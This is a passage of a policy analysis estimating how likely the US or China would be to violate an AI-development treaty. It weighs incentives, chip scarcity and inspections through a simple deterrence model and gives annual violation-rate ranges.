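The adjustment for incentives is the largest judgement in any of these forecasts. One argument is that the historical rates are too optimistic because no earlier treaty limited anything as valuable as AI. Lonergan quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins". Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, an agreement that froze the American lead would give China a strong reason to cheat even if it signed. If the gain *G* rises from 4 to 20 while the loss *L* stays at 6, the *d* needed to meet the deterrence condition rises from 0.4 to 0.77.

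But high stakes also make restraint more valuable. In Gan's example, a lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation. A government that fears losing control of AI has more reason to avoid a race than one that sees AI only as a weapon, so restraint depends heavily on what leaders believe. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This suggests that leaders in Washington currently fear losing the lead more than they fear losing control of AI.

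The opposite argument is that history is too pessimistic a guide, because a country can't secretly train a large model without chips that only a few companies can make. China's own chip production is severely constrained and at least a generation behind, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which advocates a ban on chip sales. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind". Scarcity makes a violation harder, slower and easier to notice. In the main example of Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, but it would need only 4.4 with as much computing power as the leader. Inspectors inside laboratories and data centres would make cheating harder still. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off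 from an airport unseen.

China's chip scarcity may not last. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, and enough of these chips could support models that compete with American ones. In November, Bessent spoke instead of a "paucity of orders" as China builds up its own industry. Either imports or domestic production would give China more chips. American companies also have a commercial interest in weaker controls. In 2022, Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at firms such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, according to an article in Lawfare.

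Chip supply also restrains China but not the United States, which already has the chips it would need to cheat. It does little to enforce a limit on research, since many useful experiments need only a few chips.

The two arguments therefore partly offset each other for data-centre declarations. A *v* between 1.5 and 6 per cent a year seems reasonable there, which gives one party a 7 to 27 per cent chance of violation over five years. China belongs in the lower half of that range while it depends on foreign chips. The argument from stakes is much stronger for a research limit, and chip supply gives no reason to go below 10 per cent a year.
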